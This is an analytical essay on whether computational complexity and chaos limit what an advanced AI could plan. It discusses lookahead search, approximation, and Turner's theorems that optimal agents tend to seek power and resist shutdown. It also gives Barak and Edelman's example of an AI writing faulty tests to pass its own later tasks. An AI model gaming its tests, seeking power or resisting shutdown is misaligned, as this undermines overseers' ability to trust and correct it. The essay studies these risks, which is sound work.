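A thousandfold increase in computing power lets an exhaustive search go about six steps further ahead when each step has three branches, and about two steps further when each has thirty. Thirty isn't many for a real decision, since three actions with ten possible outcomes each already give that many.

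In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, the writer Gwern considers every step of the critics' argument questionable or false. As Gwern sets it out, the argument is that most tasks that matter are computationally hard, so the best agent can solve only slightly larger problems than its rivals, earns only slightly more by solving them, and ends up only slightly better off in the long run.

One reply is that the table assumes the planner examines all its options. A planner that can reliably discard 27 of every 30 moves has only three to consider at each step, which takes it from the table's middle column to its right column. With a billion sequences, it can look 18 steps ahead instead of six. Searching that far without discarding anything would take about 4 × 10^17 times as much computing power. AlphaZero's policy output narrows its search in roughly this way. But the planner may discard the right move,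 as Leela did in the puzzles where it missed a forced mate.

Ramez Naam made a related argument about machines that design better machines. If the difficulty of designing an intelligence grows with the square of its level, an AI twice as capable as its design team could design one only √2 (about 1.4) times as capable as the team, or about 70 percent as capable as itself. Gwern replies that the AI could copy itself and get 100 percent. The calculation also holds computing power fixed. Under the same square law, a thousand times more computing power would allow a design about 32 times as capable.

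### Worst cases and approximate answers

Many problems that are hard in the worst case are manageable in practice. The travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of cities, is NP-hard. With 85,900 cities there are more than 10^386,000 possible routes, yet Gwern reports that researchers have solved a problem of that size exactly. For 1,904,711 places around the world, they have found a route within 0.0474 percent of the shortest. In planning, one program solved a satellite-scheduling problem with about 20 million true-or-false variables in 14.5 seconds, not counting the time to translate the problem into logic.

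These examples show that some NP-hard problems are within reach, but not that approximation always makes planning easy. The lower bounds on queries also apply to near-optimal plans, so some problems take exponential effort even to solve approximately. Route planning has helpful structure because the planner knows every distance, can measure a whole route immediately, and can improve it by swapping a few stops. Planning to win a war or dominate an industry has much less of this structure.

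*10 quick takes about AGI* goes further than Gwern and argues that complexity theory has no practical implications for the limits of AI. A reader commenting on the forum version of *Complexity no bar to AI* is more moderate, accepting that there are many exceptions but calling complexity a decent guide to difficulty, especially the average difficulty of finding an approximate answer. Average difficulty is a better test than worst-case difficulty, but nobody knows what it is for the plans that matter here.

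### A claimed proof that human-like AI is infeasible

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) make the more sweeping claim that nobody can feasibly build human-like AI by training it on data. In their proof, an engineer can draw perfect samples of what people do in different situations and can use any learning method, including ones not yet invented. The engineer has to find a program, below a given size, that picks human-like behaviour slightly more often than chance.

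Van Rooij and colleagues prove that no efficient method can do this for every possible source of data, unless NP-hard problems have fast randomised solutions. They show that such a method would also solve a problem already known to be intractable. In that problem, either some small program predicts the data perfectly or no small program does noticeably better than chance, and the task is to tell which. The proof does not use the Exponential Time Hypothesis, so the refutation does not affect the proof.

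Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, accepts that learning from arbitrary data is hard but points out that the proof doesn't use the fact that the data describe people. The same proof would show that no program can learn to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection, although neural networks already do this. It would also rule out learning to tell dark images from bright ones.

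Knowing a rule's structure can greatly reduce the number of examples needed to learn it. Suppose thirty yes-or-no facts describe a situation, and an unknown rule assigns one of two behaviours to each situation. If the rule could be anything, seeing the behaviours for half of the roughly one billion situations would reveal nothing about the other half. But if the learner knows that the rule depends on only one fact, there are just 60 candidates. After 16 random examples, the chance that any wrong candidate still fits is less than 0.1 percent.

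The theorem covers only rules that a short program can compute. These include rules that scramble their inputs as a cryptographic code does. Guerzhoy notes that nobody has shown that human behaviour works this way, though he does not claim to have proved that human-like AI is feasible. The theorem is also about imitation, but a planner can outperform people without imitating them, as AlphaZero did at chess.

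### Prediction in a chaotic world

In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially, so even a perfect reasoner eventually cannot predict what will happen. Heninger (2023), in *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, calculates how quickly this happens when a ball bounces between three disks, each 2 cm in radius and at least 5 cm from the others. Each bounce multiplies the error in the ball's position by at least five. An initial error of 10^-10 metres, about the width of an atom, grows to at least 2.4 cm after 12 bounces. That is more than the radius of a disk, so the planner no longer knows whether the ball will hit the next one.

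Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, point out that the length of such forecasts grows only logarithmically with the precision of measurement. In their pinball example, measuring a thousand times more precisely extends the forecast by about four bounces. Lookahead depth grows logarithmically with computation in the same way, but guidance can't extend the pinball forecast because the missing information is about the ball.

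Limits on prediction rule out some plans. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) describes a story in which an AI says something that slightly changes its listener's tone of voice in the next conversation, starting a long chain of events that ends in catastrophe. No intelligence could predict every link in such a chain.

But the limit can be further away than people think. Meteorologists have long believed that detailed weather forecasts are impossible beyond about two weeks. In *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, Vonich and Hakim (2025) optimised the starting conditions for 2020 forecasts by the AI weather model GraphCast. This cut the average error at ten days by 86 percent, and the forecasts remained useful beyond 30 days. In a different weather model, the same starting conditions reduced errors by at most 21 percent, so much of the gain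 probably came from compensating for GraphCast's faults. Nobody yet knows whether forecasters could find such starting conditions in real time.

A planner can also avoid needing long forecasts. Heninger observes that professional pinball players catch the ball and aim it up predictable ramps, which keeps it away from the chaotic parts of the table. In the forum discussion of *Superintelligence is not omniscience*, a commenter argues that an AI could likewise choose plans that do not require predicting unpredictable events.

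Feedback also limits how far errors grow. If a player could correct the ball's path to within 0.1 mm after every bounce, the error at the next bounce would be around 0.5 mm, no matter how many bounces came before. *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* gives the example of a double pendulum, which moves chaotically when left free but can be held upright by rapid vibration. It adds that if chaos made planning useless, people couldn't plan either. The disagreement is therefore about how much predictable structure people have left unused, and the chaos argument does not show that little remains.

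Feedback requires access and speed, which a planner may not have. For example, a power company can adjust its water releases every month but has no control over the rain.

### Long-term plans and people with AI tools

Barak and Edelman made a more careful argument for a limit in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022). They accept that AI will outperform people at many technical tasks. They call a goal short-term if someone can judge the result on its own merits, as with a bridge design or a piece of software. Running a company or a country involves long-term goals, because nobody can assess the strategy with confidence until it has played out. They ask whether an AI pursuing long-term goals would beat people helped by AI tools built for short-term goals.

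They expect the benefit of extra intelligence to shrink as the planning horizon grows, because beyond some point complicated models forecast no better than simple rules of thumb. They also cite Swedish army entrance tests, in which later chief executives of large companies scored about 0.85 standard deviations above average and later doctors about 1.2. If intelligence were the key to long-term leadership, they argue, leaders should have scored higher than doctors.

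AI Impacts offers another explanation for the Swedish scores. Companies may accept somewhat less intelligence in exchange for qualities such as charisma. AI Impacts concludes that Barak and Edelman's argument gives reason to think a long-term AI would have a smaller advantage than one might expect, but doesn't show that the advantage would be close to zero.

Barak and Edelman also expect long-term planning to be hard to train. If the reward comes only at the end and each step might lead to a dead end, the learner rarely gets a reward. With a 10 percent chance of a dead end at each step, only about one attempt in 38,000 gets through 100 steps. But this obstacle shrinks as the learner improves. If practice on shorter tasks reduces the chance per step to 0.1 percent, about 90 percent of attempts get through.

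Recent agents can finish software tasks that take people a week, but that doesn't settle whether intractability limits what an advanced AI could plan. These tasks are short-term goals in Barak and Edelman's sense, because tests can grade the finished software immediately.

### Beating rivals without playing perfectly

A planner can win without being near optimal, as long as it is better than its opponents. Gwern compares Magnus Carlsen's peak chess rating of 2882 with the 3358 of Komodo, a leading program in 2016. The rating difference implies an expected score of about 94 percent for Komodo. If that were its chance of winning each game, it would win 99.8 percent of five-game matches. Komodo was not a perfect player, and later programs are stronger.

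Even the small advantage that Barak and Edelman's argument allows could matter if rivals compete often enough. Someone who wins 51 percent of independent contests has barely better than even odds in any one of them, but about a 98 percent chance of winning the majority of 10,001. An AI could therefore profit from a tiny edge by trading or negotiating thousands of times, but it could not rely on that edge if it had to stake everything on a single attempt to seize power.

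People can also copy successful strategies and use AI tools of their own, which reduces an advanced AI's advantage. How much this helps depends on how good the tools are and whether their users can trust them.

### Making the world easier to plan in

A planner can also change the problem. Gwern gives the example of warehouses where robots use lines or barcodes on the floor to work out where they are, so they don't need to see as well as a person.

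The workshop with thirty machines shows how much computation such a change can save. If the manager can service only one machine a week, every decision depends on the condition of all thirty, and the table has 2^30 rows. If the owner pays for enough service bays to handle every machine at once, each machine becomes a separate problem with two states. Thirty small tables with 60 rows in total then give the best policy, without any improvement in the planning method.

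An agent with enough money and authority can replace hard planning problems with easier ones, which weakens the case that intractability caps what an advanced AI could plan. This also gives the agent a reason to acquire money and authority, whatever its final goal.

### Theorems about optimal agents

Several arguments for AI risk hold that agents with very different goals would all seek resources and resist being shut down. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, turned this idea into theorems about Markov decision processes. They define the power of a state as the average value an optimal agent could obtain from it across many possible reward functions:

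power(s) = ((1 − g) / g) × average over R of [ V_R(s) − R(s) ].

Here R is a reward function over states, V_R is its optimal value function, and g is the discount factor. Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward for being in the current state, which the agent can no longer affect. If rewards are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, a state the agent can never leave has power 1/2. If the agent can move from a state to either of two others and stay there, that state has power 2/3, the average of the higher of two random rewards. With three such choices, its power is 3/4.

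The theorems show that an action is optimal for at least as many reward functions as another if it leads to a copy of all the other's options, plus some more. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) illustrates this with a simplified game of Pac-Man. A ghost kills Pac-Man if he goes left, but if he goes right he survives and can reach either a cherry or an apple. There are six ways to assign values of 10, 5 and 0 to death, the cherry and the apple. Death has the highest value in two of them, so staying alive is optimal in the other four.

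Turner and Tadepalli's theorem doesn't assume optimality, so it can apply to trained systems, none of which are optimal. It requires only that the decision rule be retargetable, meaning that changing its settings can redirect it from a smaller set of outcomes to a larger one. Suppose that for each setting that makes an agent choose death, n different settings make it choose survival, and no survival setting is counted for more than one death setting. Then at least n times as many settings lead to survival as to death.

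The theorem covers some very crude rules. A program that reads a number from 1 to 6 and chooses death only if the number is 1 does not optimise anything, but five of its six settings keep it alive. A rule that chooses death regardless of its settings is not retargetable, so the theorem does not apply to it. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that more useful training methods will be more retargetable, because people want to direct them towards many tasks.

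### What survives approximation

Random mistakes weaken the tendency but do not remove it. Suppose Pac-Man takes the best action 80 percent of the time and otherwise goes left or right at random. Averaged over the six assignments of value, he survives 0.8 × 2/3 + 0.2 × 1/2 = 63 percent of the time, compared with 67 percent for an optimal player.

A short horizon can remove the incentive to keep options open. In an example from Turner and colleagues, an agent with a discount factor of 0 cares only about the next reward. If all states draw their rewards from the same distribution, the path with more later options is no more likely to be best than the path with fewer. An approximate planner could behave the same way if its search stops before it reaches the rewards that the extra options make available. But it might still learn to keep its options open from the value estimates at the end of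 its search, as a chess program learns that an extra rook is valuable without searching to checkmate.

The theorems' conclusions also hold for most reward functions, not all, and designers do not choose reward functions at random. In the Pac-Man example, they could pick one of the two assignments that favour death. A system that always accepts shutdown is possible even if most reward functions would make a system resist it.

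A trained system may also pursue something other than the reward used in training. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) says that the theory predicts power-seeking only insofar as a learned policy optimises its training reward. Turner and Tadepalli note that reward adjusts a network during training but does not ensure that the network will pursue reward in new situations. The theorems therefore give reason to expect that many goals would favour keeping options open, but they don't establish how likely a particular system is to seek power over people.

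### Approximation as a safety margin

An approximate planner may fail to find a harmful plan that an optimal one would carry out. Suppose the only harmful plan is a particular sequence of ten actions, with 30 options at each step. There are about 5.9 × 10^14 sequences, so a planner that tries a billion at random has roughly a 1 in 590,000 chance of finding it.

That margin can disappear quickly. If people ran the planner a million times a day, it would find the plan about once or twice a day. If training taught it to consider only three promising actions at each step, and the harmful plan used those actions, it could check all 59,049 sequences in one run. More computing power can have an equally abrupt effect. With 30 options per step, a planner that examines a million sequences cannot find a payoff six steps away, but one that examines a billion can. Tests of the smaller planner would not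 reveal this difference.

Limiting a search can still make a system safer when its model or objective is wrong. The delivery robot, for example, did better when it compared two routes than when it compared eight. But its designers could choose the best limit only if they knew roughly how common the errors in its model were.

Approximation also makes behaviour harder to predict from the stated objective. An optimal planner would never take an action that was clearly worse under its objective, but an approximate planner might. Simplified hydropower plans drained reservoirs although their objective was to keep costs low, and the collision-avoidance networks turned an aircraft back into an intruder's path although their objective was to keep the two apart.

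People can exploit a planner's remaining errors, as the attacks on KataGo did. This could help them stop a hostile AI, but finding the KataGo attack required thousands of GPU-days and a fixed copy of the program to practise against. A hostile AI might not give them the copy or the time. Criminals, however, could study a publicly available planner for as long as they liked.

Barak and Edelman propose limiting an AI's planning horizon on purpose. They imagine an AI that writes code and also writes the tests for its own future work. It could write a faulty test now, lose some reward on the current task, and pass later tasks easily. If it lost 1 point now and gained half a point on each of ten later tasks, a system maximising its total would come out 4 points ahead. A system trained to maximise its score on each task separately would have no reason to write the faulty test. This safeguard need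 not weaken as computers get faster, unlike one that depends on a lack of computing power. Barak and Edelman acknowledge that training on short tasks might still produce long-term goals by accident, but they expect preventing this to be easier than aligning an AI designed to care about the long term.
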